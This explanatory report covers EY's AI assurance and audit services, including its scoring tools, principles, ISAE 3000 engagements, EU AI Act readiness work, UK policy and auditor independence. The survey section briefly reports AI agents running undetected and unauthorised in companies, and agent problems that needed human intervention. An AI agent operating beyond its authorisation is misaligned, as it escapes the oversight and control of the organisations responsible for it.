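# EY and the business of auditing AI

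## What EY is and what it sells as AI assurance

EY, formerly Ernst & Young, is one of the Big Four accountancy networks, which audit most large listed companies. The others are Deloitte, KPMG and PwC. Besides auditing accounts, EY advises on tax, runs a large consulting business and helps companies with strategy and takeovers. Since 2018 it has offered ways to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy. It now sells much of that work as assurance, the profession's word for independent checking, although a good part of it is advice.

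EY is a network of legally separate member firms that work in more than 150 countries. Ernst & Young Global Limited, the UK company at the centre, serves no clients. A buyer therefore signs with a national firm, such as Ernst & Young LLP in the United States (EY US), and the services on offer can differ by country.

The network took in $57 billion in its 2026 financial year. Bramwell (2026), in *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026*, ranks it third among the world's accounting firms and puts its growth at 7% in dollars. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *EY global revenue hits $57bn*, gives nearly 5%, and currency movements probably explain the difference. *EY Global posts 4% growth to reach $53.2 billion in revenue* (Consulting.us, 2025) splits the previous year's revenue by service line: $17.9 billion from assurance, $16.4 billion from consulting, $12.7 billion from tax and $6.2 billion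 from EY-Parthenon, the strategy and deals arm. Assurance was the largest line but brought in only about a third of the total. EY (2025) also reported that AI-related revenue grew by 30% that year, but it gave no base amount and did not separate building AI from checking it.

### Who relies on the result

Audit, assurance and consulting differ mainly in who relies on the result. In a financial audit, an independent firm gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, and investors and lenders rely on that opinion. Other assurance engagements cover subjects such as carbon emissions or the controls around a computer system. The practitioner tests the subject against a stated standard and reports a conclusion for outsiders to use. A consultant reports to the client, who chooses what to examine and may keep the findings private.

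Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen loan applications. It can hire EY to find weaknesses in the model and make recommendations. But to convince its regulator or customers that the model is under control, the bank needs someone independent to test a specific claim about the model and sign a conclusion.

The international standard for such engagements, where the subject is something other than historical accounts, is ISAE 3000 (Revised). *Criteria* are the written standard against which the practitioner measures the subject, and they have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "A named officer approved every change to the model before release" works as a criterion, but "the model is trustworthy" doesn't, because two competent testers could look at the same evidence and disagree. *Independence* is freedom from financial interests, business ties and earlier work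 that could bias the practitioner or appear to. *Reasonable assurance* takes more evidence and ends in a positive opinion that the controls meet the criteria. *Limited assurance* takes less evidence, and the practitioner reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the controls don't meet the criteria.

An obvious source of criteria for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for an organisation's system of managing AI. BusinessWorld's *What boards should demand from AI* distinguishes an audit of whether a company's practices conform to that standard from an audit of whether a particular model performs within approved limits and without unintended bias. A company can have an exemplary management system and still deploy an inaccurate model. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out the competence required of bodies that certify AI management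 systems.

EY uses the broader term "AI assessment" in a 2025 paper. The term covers voluntary and mandatory work, from a gap analysis for managers to a formal audit, so a buyer has to ask which kind is being offered.

### The Trusted AI score

EY's first attempt at judging AI was a conceptual framework called Trusted AI, launched in 2018. A year later EY (2019) announced the Trusted AI Platform, software built on the framework, and described it as the first product to help enterprises quantify the trustworthiness of AI. Cathy Cobey, then EY's global advisory leader for trusted AI, said transparency and accountability are the qualities that earn trust, and listed them alongside reliability, performance and security, which are older concerns about any computer system. Her colleague Keith Strier added bias to the list of concerns, arguing that a neural network trained on biased data may be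 impossible to fix.

The platform worked from a questionnaire. Developers, executive sponsors or risk staff described a system through a web interface, and an analytical model turned their answers into three scores, which EY explains as follows:

- **Technical risk** reflects the underlying technologies, the operating environment and the system's degree of autonomy.
- **Stakeholder risk** reflects the financial, emotional and physical impact on users, together with reputational, regulatory and legal exposure.
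- **Control effectiveness** reflects whether controls exist and whether they work.

Stakeholder risk multiplied technical risk, and effective controls then brought the product down. What remained was the system's residual risk.

EY's public description leaves out the scales and weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. A document-sorting model with a technical risk of 4 would score 4 if it files invoices, with an impact multiplier of 1, and 12 if it sorts hospital referrals, with a multiplier of 3. Controls that halve the risk would lower the hospital score to 6. Users could also alter an input, such as the system's autonomy, and see the forecast effect on risk before making the change.

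The multiplier is sensible because the same technology deserves more scrutiny where it can do more harm. The inputs are the weakness, since the answers came from the people who built, sponsored or managed the system, and EY's description does not include a step in which EY tests the model itself. A team that overrated its controls would have lowered its own score. The categories also varied. The launch announcement counted a system's objective towards the technical score, while the product page puts goals and objectives under stakeholder risk. The product was closer to a structured self-assessment than to a service that "assigns numerical values to the trustworthiness of an AI system", as VentureBeat generously described it. It was useful for ranking a company's systems against each other but of little use to an outsider.

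### Nine principles, and what an assessor could test

In September 2024 EY set out nine principles for responsible AI: accountability, data protection, reliability, security, transparency, explainability, fairness, compliance and sustainability. EY's *Responsible AI principles* keeps three phrases from the original framework: purposeful design, agile governance and vigilant supervision. Roughly, they mean building safeguards in from the start, adapting the rules as law and technology change, and monitoring a system after release. The nine principles also cover the concerns of 2019. Transparency, accountability, reliability and security are now separate principles, while bias falls under fairness and performance under reliability.

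EY checked its definitions against the work of standards bodies and governments, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the OECD. But the principles are mainly rules for EY itself, which says its teams follow them when they develop and use AI. EY did not write them as criteria for an assurance engagement, and turning them into criteria would take a lot of work, as the fairness principle shows.

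EY defines group fairness as protected and unprotected groups having an equal probability of being in the "positive predicted class", which for the bank means getting the loan. An assessor can test this by comparing approval rates. But EY calls it "equality of opportunity", a name that machine-learning researchers usually give to a different test, in which *qualified* members of each group have the same chance of approval. A model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are creditworthy in group A and 300 in group B. A model that approves all the creditworthy applicants and no one else gives qualified members of both groups the same chance of approval, but it fails EY's test because it approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Before collecting any data, an assessor would have to decide which test applies and how large a gap is tolerable,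 which EY doesn't specify.

EY also wants developers to justify and document the trade-offs they make between group fairness and individual fairness, which means treating similar people alike. This is easier to test, because an assessor can ask for the document. That is a legitimate check on governance, but a report that confirmed the paperwork would not show the bank's applicants whether the model treats them fairly.

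Reliability comes closer to a usable standard. EY defines precision as the share of positive predictions that prove true, and accuracy as the share of all predictions that are correct. A footnote limits the precision measure to systems that sort things into categories. For large language models, EY suggests using a numerical measure of distance from the right answer but doesn't specify one.

EY's guidance on AI governance offers clients a more practical tool, a template risk control framework with 10 control domains and 34 sub-domains. The framework links risks to principles. For example, the risk of failing to inform people that AI affects them, or to get their consent, falls under transparency, compliance and security. These operational controls are much closer to testable criteria than the principles are, because a company either carries out a procedure or does not.

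EY has kept using the Trusted AI name after the score that went with it fell out of use. *Trusted AI that helps organizations scale with confidence*, an EY US marketing page from November 2026, describes Trusted AI as an outcome in which a company can show that its AI-enabled decisions are governed, secure, explainable, observable, accountable and aligned with business objectives, a list that does not include fairness.

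### What a client can buy

EY has gradually moved this work towards its assurance practice. In May 2024 it released an AI assurance framework to more than 130,000 assurance staff and planned to bring about 9,000 technology risk specialists into the same service line (EY, 2024). The framework is an internal guide to thinking about the AI that companies use, including in their financial reporting, and clients cannot buy it. EY now lists Cobey, the former advisory leader, as global responsible AI leader for assurance. In November 2026 it introduced a US role, the assurance forward deployed engineer, which combines assurance fundamentals with AI and engineering skills (EY, 2026).

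EY's main recent launch was a suite of AI assurance services, announced in April 2026, for both companies whose accounts it audits and those whose accounts it does not (EY, 2026). The suite covers diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls. EY says it helps organisations assess their readiness, manage AI risks and support accountability, which is the work of an adviser. In the announcement, EY does not set out criteria, specify reasonable or limited assurance, or promise a signed opinion. Some engagements may well end in a signed opinion, but a buyer could not tell from EY's description. EY also called the complexities of giving assurance on AI "dynamic and still emerging".

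KPMG has been more explicit. Its catalogue lists "AI assurance and attestation" as a formal, independent service, separate from model validation and control testing, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*. Attestation is the American term for an engagement in which an accountant reports a conclusion on someone else's claim.

EY is clearer about its Responsible AI Readiness Assessment. EY scores a client in six areas: AI strategy, policies and procedures, governance and accountability, training and awareness, ethical foundations, and third-party risk. The client receives a report that grades its maturity in each area, recommends next steps and sets out a roadmap towards meeting the EU AI Act. EY and the client then settle the plan together, so the service is advice. None of the six areas requires anyone to run a model and measure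 its errors, so the bank could score well with a poor loan model. EY's *Assurance Services* advertises a similar readiness assessment in the US, to find gaps in governance and controls before a system goes live. EY US sells it from its assurance practice, so the word "assurance" doesn't reliably indicate what the client will get.

Know Your AI, another US offer, addresses the newer worry that company leaders may not know what their AI agents have authority to do, what informed the agents' actions or who answers for the outcome. The summary of EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) promises accountability through evidence, controls and human oversight but does not mention an opinion for outsiders. EY markets the offer among its AI services.

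EY includes formal products such as SOC reports, attestations and ISO certification in the catalogue it presents to US clients alongside its AI work. A SOC (System and Organization Controls) report lets a service provider show its customers an accountant's conclusions about its controls, and a certificate records that a management system meets a standard. People other than the client can see these documents, but neither is a general verdict that an AI model is safe or accurate. EY also advises companies seeking certification. In a case study that EY's *Responsible AI* promotes, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, gained ISO 42001 certification "with EY's help".

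Other services are still partly forecasts. EY's *Building trust through assurance in an AI-driven world* expects that maturing technology and regulation "will give rise to" new kinds of assurance. The candidates include:

- independent evaluation of new AI platforms and of the vendors that supply them
- continuing checks for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change
- attestation that a company can trace its data from origin to use
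- algorithmic audits
- real-time monitoring of AI agents

The categories overlap in the entry on algorithmic audits. In a single sentence, EY describes these audits as both an objective assessment of whether a system produces reliable outcomes and a framework for managers to deploy AI with confidence. A bank's regulator could use the assessment, but the framework is meant for the bank itself.

EY's service pages list no prices, test procedures or sample reports for this work. Commercial confidentiality explains some of that, and a consultant does not have to explain its methods to the public. But the value of assurance depends on whether outsiders can interpret the report. Readers of a financial audit opinion can look up the standards behind it. Someone who hears that EY has assessed a company's AI needs to know at least the criteria, the scope and the level of assurance, and EY's marketing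 includes none of these.

### The EU AI Act

EY ties its readiness work most closely to the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems. It requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media, and places few new obligations on most other AI. The high-risk class covers a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and some biometrics. It also covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products or is itself such a product, as with some medical devices.

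Most of the obligations apply to *providers*, who develop a system or market it under their own name. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, govern the training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. *Deployers*, who use a system in their work, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

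A conformity assessment often does not require an outside auditor. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied EU-recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which may also require a notified body.

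The loan-screening bank therefore has no duty under the Act to hire EY or anyone else for its conformity assessment. EY sells the bank help with preparation. The readiness roadmap and the "EU AI Act Health Check" score that EY displays with it can show where the bank falls short. Neither replaces the provider's own assessment or a notified body's certificate, and a high score has no legal effect.

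The deadlines behind this advice have changed. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. EY's readiness page still refers to "forthcoming regulation", which is accurate for the high-risk duties but not for the bans on prohibited practices, which have applied since February 2025. Clients with older roadmaps should check all the deadlines.

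### Comparing the rules

EY also compares AI rules across countries, partly as a service to clients who operate in many of them. One article, which it promotes alongside its responsible AI services, covers eight jurisdictions. In the 2024 principles, EY singled out three laws. It described the EU AI Act as the most comprehensive, and New York City's law on bias in hiring tools and China's rules on generative AI as more established. It advised keeping to a consistent standard across regions and avoiding duplicated effort where laws overlap.

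The 2025 paper on assessments gives one reason that is hard. Accounting Today's *The three ways to assess AI* reports that EY found rules with the same aim can require different measurements, and that New York City's requirements for measuring bias in hiring differ from those in Colorado and Illinois. New York City requires an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the figures in the loan example came from a hiring tool, the ratio would be 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. Employers must publish these ratios, but the city sets no minimum ratio. An assessor could therefore meet all of New York City's requirements without establishing whether the tool is lawful elsewhere.

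Later events have supported this point about divergence more than the expectation of steadily growing regulation. In August 2025, two months after the paper, Colorado postponed its AI law, and the EU's delay followed. EY has adjusted its American marketing. On its Trusted AI page of November 2026, EY US promotes an article on how "AI deregulation" lets companies create their own governance frameworks and gain a competitive advantage. In Europe, EY still offers its governance work as preparation for the rules.

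## EY's case for accountancy firms as AI auditors

*AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper that EY produced with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the profession's global body, makes the fullest case for having accountants check AI. EY argues that many AI assessments go wrong before testing begins because nobody has settled their purpose, their subject, their method and criteria, or who is fit to carry them out. Accountants have spent decades settling these questions for other subjects, and EY argues that their answers can be applied to AI.

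EY supports the premise by comparing existing rules. The G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI calls for outside testing but doesn't specify who should do it or what they should examine. By contrast, New York City's law on hiring tools specifies the calculation and requires an independent third party to make it. EY also found policymakers using "audit", "assurance", "certification" and "verification" interchangeably, and some people use "audit" even for investigative journalism.

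The case for accountancy firms relies on rules the profession already has. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may accept only engagements that have a rational purpose, an appropriate subject and suitable criteria that readers can consult. A separate code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants covers conflicts of interest, and professional bodies can discipline members who break it. In a foreword, IFAC's chief executive, Lee White, calls accountants "already equipped to evaluate systems, interpret data, apply consistent frameworks".

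This is a good argument for using accountancy's methods, but it is weaker as a case for hiring accountants. Other competent practitioners can use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as accountants' own, so a specialist AI testing firm could adopt it. EY doesn't claim a monopoly either. It accepts red teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses) and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) as possible methods, and says assessors need technical knowledge of AI. The commercial interest is plainer in the press release, where Marie-Laure Delarue, who leads EY's assurance business, described a growing demand for trust services that "align with EY's existing capabilities" (EY, 2025).

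### What, how and who

EY reduces the design of an assessment to three questions: what to assess, how, and who should do it. The answer to "what" begins with one of three types, which the loan-screening bank could buy separately or together:

- A governance assessment examines whether the bank has the policies, processes and people to manage its AI.
- A conformity assessment examines whether a system complies with a law, regulation or standard.
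- A performance assessment measures the model itself, for example how accurate it is and whether it discriminates.

EY acknowledges that the types of assessment overlap. A check of the bank's management system against ISO/IEC 42001 is both a governance and a conformity assessment. The bank must also decide when the assessment takes place and whether the assessor looks at the training data, algorithms and safeguards or only at the outcomes.

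"How" covers the criteria, the evidence and the form of the report. Some assessors give an opinion, while others only list the procedures they performed, and a reader who mistakes a list for an opinion will rely on it too much. "Who" concerns the assessor's competence, objectivity and professional accountability.

EY acknowledges that AI is hard to audit under this scheme. Because of model drift, a report can become "outdated and misleading" while people still rely on it. Outputs also vary from one run to the next, so a second assessor may not be able to reproduce the first one's result. EY proposes stating in advance how much variation is acceptable for the use in question. It also concedes that "fairness", "trustworthiness" and "transparency" are ambiguous on their own, and adds in a footnote that vague criteria can make it difficult to give assurance at all. Technical standards may also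 not keep up with the technology.

These limits weaken performance assessments most. A financial auditor measures accounts against detailed accounting rules that companies, investors and courts already recognise. ISAE 3000 sets out how to test a subject against criteria, but it doesn't supply the criteria, and no comparable body of rules defines a fair loan model. Germany's institute of public auditors has partly filled this gap with IDW PS 861, a 2023 standard for voluntary audits of AI systems. It groups criteria under ethics, law, traceability, IT security and performance. An auditor can examine only whether a company's measures are adequately designed, or also whether they work in practice, with reasonable assurance in both cases. But the auditor is examining the company's own description of its system, including management's commentary on how far the system meets the selected criteria.

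Governance is easier to audit because ISO/IEC 42001 supplies the requirements. EY pairs that standard with ISAE 3000 in its appendix case study but describes the engagement only in outline.

### An illustrative engagement

In this made-up example, a bank has 40 AI systems. Its managers claim that their AI management system met ISO/IEC 42001 throughout 2026, and they hire an accountancy firm to test the claim under ISAE 3000.

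1. The firm confirms that it has no conflict of interest and that its team understands AI. It agrees with the bank on the subject (the management system), the criteria (the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001), the level of assurance and the intended readers.
2. The firm plans a test for each important requirement. One is that the bank assess how its AI systems could affect people and society, and keep the results.
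3. It compares the bank's list of 40 systems with purchasing and network records, because a system missing from the list could never turn up in the sample.
4. It picks 10 systems at random and asks for each impact assessment, checking the date, the approval and whether the document describes the system as the bank now uses it. Nine assessments are complete. The tenth system, which ranks job applicants, went live without one.
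5. The firm finds out why, and considers whether the gap is material, meaning large or serious enough to affect a reader's decision.

One failure in a sample of 10 suggests about four among all 40 systems, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. If 14 of the 40 systems had no assessment, a random draw of 10 would still include at most one of them about 6% of the time, so the firm can't rule out 14 missing assessments by the usual 95% standard. To give reasonable assurance, it would have to check more systems, perhaps all 40, or find other strong evidence, such as a software control that blocks any release without an assessment.

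A firm giving limited assurance might have planned less work, mostly interviews and a reading of the procedures. Once it knew about the missing document, however, it too would have to investigate until it could judge whether the gap was material. Simplified, its conclusion and the reasonable-assurance version would read like this:

| Level | If the gap is immaterial | If it is material but confined to one area |
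|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the management system met ISO/IEC 42001 in all material respects. | In our opinion, except for the missing impact assessment, the management system met ISO/IEC 42001 in all material respects. |
| Limited assurance | Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the management system failed to meet ISO/IEC 42001 in any material respect. | Except for the missing impact assessment, nothing came to our attention to suggest that the management system failed to meet ISO/IEC 42001 in any material respect. |

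The firm tested only the management system, so none of its four conclusions means that a model is safe. A completed impact assessment might accurately record that the loan model rejects many creditworthy applicants and that the bank accepted the risk. To reach a conclusion about the model, the firm would have to test it against performance criteria, such as a maximum error rate on a specified set of applications. That conclusion would apply only to the version and period tested.

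Accountants also compete with certification bodies for the governance work. These bodies check companies against ISO management standards, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for those that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. An ISAE 3000 report would give readers more explanation than a certificate, because it has to summarise the work done as well as state the conclusion.

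### EY and the rule-makers

EY also tries to influence the rules. *AI assessments* has six EY authors, of whom four work in public policy or regulation and two lead on AI in EY's assurance practice. One of the four, Ansgar Koene, chaired the working group for a standard on algorithmic bias at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The paper advises governments to consider what voluntary or mandatory assessments could do, endorse standards that work across borders, and help increase the supply of assessors, including through accredited training. The advice is reasonable, and following it would also enlarge a market in which EY sells.

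The British government identified a similar problem but proposed a different solution. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which employed an estimated 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It put the market's potential at more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

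The department could not tell how good assurance firms' services were. Certifications in AI assurance existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The department cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The firms struggled to recruit people who combined machine learning with law and governance. Clients, worried about confidentiality, often withheld the data and documents an assessor needs. Assessors and developers also had few places to do research together.

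The department weighed three ways to raise quality:

- *Professionalisation* would certify or register individuals.
- *Process certification* would give a quality mark to a method, such as a bias audit.
- *Accreditation* would vouch for the firms.

The department chose professionalisation for the near term. Certifying methods now might imply a consensus on good practice that doesn't exist, and there were too few standards to base accreditation on. The department did not decide between certifying people, which involves training them, and registering them, which means judging their existing skills against professional standards. It thought setting up a regulated body immediately might be premature.

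The model of qualifications and professional standards is familiar to accountants, which partly supports EY's case. But the department wants to build a new profession, and its main example was the UK Cyber Security Council. In research with the Alan Turing Institute, the department found no clear route into AI auditing and listed internal audit as one of several fields whose training might help, alongside data science, cybersecurity and software engineering.

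So far, the follow-up has mostly consisted of setting up groups. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the tasks of the group that the roadmap promised, which are to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, supplies the vice-chair and leads on professionalisation, and the founding members include UKAS and the British Standards Institution. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes certification or registration as still a question for the group to explore. In June 2026 the trade body techUK announced in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that it would lead the industry advisory group. The department had also promised an £11 million innovation fund, with applications opening in spring 2026. The Starmer government published the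 roadmap as a policy paper, which doesn't bind the government that replaced it in 2026.

### EY's evidence of need

Most of EY's evidence that companies need outside help comes from its own surveys. On 15 September 2026, EY announced the results of its AI Risk and Governance Survey (EY 2026), for which EY US polled 202 senior AI decision-makers at large American public companies. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely 2026) describes the companies as worth more than $1 billion, whereas *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes 2026) puts the threshold at $1 billion in annual revenue. Richard Jackson, who co-wrote *AI assessments*, also co-wrote EY's article on the results, *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain 2026).

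Of the respondents, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. Neely also reports that 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. About half of the 91% piloting or deploying agents had not updated their governance to cover them.

Another 47% said their company had bypassed governance. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, writes that they "know" it did so to deploy AI faster. Neely adds "at some point", so the figure may include companies that did it only once as well as those that do it regularly.

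Some of this is believable because executives rarely gain by telling a pollster that their company broke its own rules, although people who run AI governance might welcome a case for a bigger budget. The detection figure could be too low, since nobody tested the companies that said they could find rogue agents. However, the sample is small. Even if EY had drawn the 202 at random, the 26% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

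The finding most useful to EY is that 92% of the companies that put AI through formal assurance reviews found problems. Neely says the reviews changed deployment decisions, which would make them worthwhile. But "problems" could mean anything from a missing signature to a dangerous fault, and companies may send their riskiest systems for review. The figure does not separate reviews by a company's own staff from reviews by outsiders, or identify those done by accountants. It also isn't compared with what ordinary software testing would have caught.

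EY published a larger survey on 3 December 2026, calling it the first Trust in Agentic AI survey (EY, 2026). It led with the finding that organisations with connected controls over their agents were more likely to report greater savings. According to EconoTimes, EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, and 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention. EY did not ask how severe these were, so the 99% combines trivial corrections with serious failures.

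Only 6% of respondents (roughly 105) had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents. In this group, 64% named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit, compared with 39% of the rest. The controls may not explain this difference, since better-run companies might have both stronger controls and larger savings, and the same person reported both. Respondents with the controls were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54% against 33%), so controls may accompany more delegation as well as more caution.

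EY had made a similar claim in its Responsible AI Pulse surveys. The first and second waves each questioned 975 top executives in 21 countries. In the first, in March and April 2025, EY (2025) found that 76% of companies were using agentic AI or planned to within a year, but only 56% were familiar with the risks. In the second, in August and September, EY (2025) reported that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to see revenue growth improve and 65% more likely to see better cost savings. Those figures are hard to use without the underlying rates, because a 34% increase could take the share of companies with improved revenue growth from 50% to 67%, or from 10% to a little over 13%.

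The second wave also tested executives' knowledge. EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly (Insurance Journal, 2025). Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY wrote the questions and decided which answers were right, so the score depends on how clear-cut the questions were. If they were fair, the result is stronger evidence for EY's claim that companies lack expertise than any of the self-assessments.

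In a survey EY published in March 2026, 45% of technology executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the previous year through employees' use of unauthorised AI tools (EY, 2026). Because the figure includes suspected leaks, the number of actual leaks is unknown.

Other sellers find similar gaps. Grant Thornton, another accountancy and advisory firm, surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March 2026, and Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that 48% said their boards had not set expectations for AI governance. This makes it less likely that EY's results are a quirk of one questionnaire, but both firms sell help with the problem they measured, so both have an incentive to find gaps. Buyers with money at stake would provide better evidence. techUK says investors now ask for assurance evidence before they invest and insurers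 consider it when deciding on cover, though techUK is itself a trade body for the industry.

EY also surveyed the public for its AI Sentiment Index of April 2025, which covered about 15,000 people in 15 countries. In the figures EY cites, 58% were concerned that organisations fail to hold themselves accountable for negative uses of AI, and 52% that they fail to comply with their own policies and with regulation. The figures do not show whether an accountant's report would ease these concerns about conduct.

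The 2026 edition, which EY (2026) released on 26 March, surveyed more than 18,000 adults in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 84% had used AI, and 16% had used AI that "acts on their behalf". Elsewhere in the release, EY describes the same 16% as users of systems that act "without human intervention", a stricter description that would exclude an assistant that asks before it buys something. EY summarized the findings as adoption outpacing confidence. This is in tension with the claim in *AI assessments* that successful adoption depends on trust. People are evidently using AI they don't fully trust, so companies may feel less pressure to pay for assurance than EY expects.

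## Can EY be independent of the AI it audits?

A company that wants its AI assessed usually chooses the assessor, agrees the scope and pays the bill. If the loan-screening bank dislikes one firm's findings, it can hire another firm next year, and both firms know it. EY also has a wider interest in the result, because it builds AI systems, advises companies on adopting them and earns fees for installing AI products from Microsoft and others. If EY's assessors reported that one of those products was unsafe, its consultants could lose far more in fees than the assessment earned.

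### EY's stake in AI

EY launched EY.ai in September 2023 as a single brand for its AI software and related advice. It had already invested $1.4 billion in buying technology companies and building AI into its existing technology, including the platform through which clients use its software. EY now uses the EY.ai name to promote generative AI to marketing chiefs and infrastructure companies, among others.

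At the same launch, EY introduced EYQ, an in-house assistant based on a large language model. EY piloted it with about 4,200 technology staff before extending it to the wider workforce. Using AI doesn't compromise an assessor's independence. Deloitte uses Microsoft's software and audits Microsoft's accounts, which the rules allow because an ordinary purchase gives the auditor no stake in the seller.

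EY's alliances with technology companies go beyond buying their products. Microsoft gave EY early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 models through its cloud service, and EY built client services on them. Other allies named at the launch included Dell, IBM, SAP and ServiceNow. In March 2025 EY announced a platform for AI agents built with Nvidia, starting with 150 agents to support 80,000 tax staff. EY gets early access to new technology, engineering help and a product to sell. Microsoft and Nvidia get a consultant that already works with the finance departments of large companies, and they sell more computing when EY's clients adopt AI.

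EY does not audit its allies Microsoft and Nvidia. Deloitte has long audited Microsoft, and PwC has long audited Nvidia. The strictest independence rules apply only to audit clients, so they do not cover EY's alliances with these two companies.

### What an auditor may sell to an audit client

The American rules date largely from the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. In the previous year Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts what the auditor of a listed company can sell to it. Under the Act and the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an audit firm that wants to sell AI services has to work through these questions:

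1. **Is the buyer an audit client?** The firm has to count the client's affiliates. It also has to count its own network, so EY US could not escape a ban by passing the work to EY in another country.
2. **Would the firm end up auditing its own work?** It cannot keep the client's books, for example, or design the systems that produce figures for the accounts.
3. **Would the firm act as management?** It can recommend, but the client has to decide.
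4. **Do the firm and the client have a business relationship?** The SEC bans direct ones and material indirect ones. The firm can still sell professional services to the client and buy its products as an ordinary customer.
5. **Has the audit committee approved the service?** This committee of independent directors must generally approve even permitted services in advance. The company then has to publish what it paid the firm for audit, audit-related, tax and other work.

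Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon all asked their shareholders in 2025 to ratify Ernst & Young LLP as their auditor. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so it doesn't have to publish audited accounts. For Alphabet, the rules would sort some possible AI services like this:

| Service for Alphabet | Could EY sell it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A signed opinion on Google's controls over model releases | Yes, with committee approval | EY tests the controls but does not run them. |
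| A readiness review with recommendations | Yes, with committee approval | Google's managers decide what to change. |
| An AI system that produces figures for Alphabet's accounts | No | EY would later audit the system's output. |
| Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release | No | That is management's job. |
| An AI product built on Google's models and marketed under both names | No | EY and Google would be business partners. |
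| Any assessment with a bonus for a favourable result | No | EY would gain by approving the model. |

The two permitted services could still conflict. If EY designed a control in detail during its review and then gave an opinion on it, EY would be checking its own work. The SEC's specific bans mostly concern the accounts, so Alphabet's audit committee would have to catch this by applying the general principle.

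The financial audit is another source of pressure. EY has audited Google since 1999, and a harsh report on Google's AI could damage a relationship worth far more than the report. The audit committee chooses the financial auditor, which gives EY some protection from an angry executive, but the bank might let the head of its AI programme choose the assessor for its AI.

### The PeopleSoft case

EY has already broken the rule on business relationships. In the 1990s it audited PeopleSoft, a maker of business software, while its tax practice sold a program for managing employees posted abroad. The program contained PeopleSoft code, and EY paid PeopleSoft royalties on the sales. EY's consultants also earned fees for installing PeopleSoft's products, and the two companies promoted each other.

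In April 2004 Brenda Murray, the SEC's chief administrative law judge, barred EY from taking on new listed audit clients for six months. She also ordered it to repay about $1.7 million in audit fees, plus interest, and to hire an outside consultant to review its independence procedures. The SEC had not alleged that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong, so EY lost the fees solely because of its relationship with the company. EY maintained that the profession's rules permitted the arrangement, but it did not appeal.

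EY's alliances with Microsoft and Nvidia look commercially similar to its arrangement with PeopleSoft. EY again combines another company's technology with its own expertise, sells the result and helps customers install it. Legally, they differ because PeopleSoft was an audit client and Microsoft and Nvidia are not, so the case does not make today's alliances improper. But the ban exists because readers have reason to doubt an auditor's opinion on a business partner's accounts, and they have the same reason to doubt EY's opinion on a partner's AI.

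### Companies that EY does not audit

When EY does not audit the buyer's accounts, its duties depend on what it is selling. It does not have to be independent to give advice. If the bank buys a readiness assessment, EY can recommend controls, help install them and recommend a Microsoft product to run them on.

An assurance engagement under ISAE 3000 requires independence, but the profession's international code is looser for these engagements than the SEC's rules are for audit clients. The code mainly covers ties that bear on the subject being tested, and it doesn't require an audit committee to approve the other services. EY has to consider the interests of its sister firms abroad only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that they threaten its independence.

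The code forbids a close business relationship with an assurance client unless the relationship is insignificant and any financial interest is immaterial. One example it gives is selling a joint product under both names. EY would therefore struggle to justify signing an assurance opinion for Microsoft on Copilot. It was able to help Microsoft prepare Copilot for ISO 42001 certification because a separate body has to issue the certificate.

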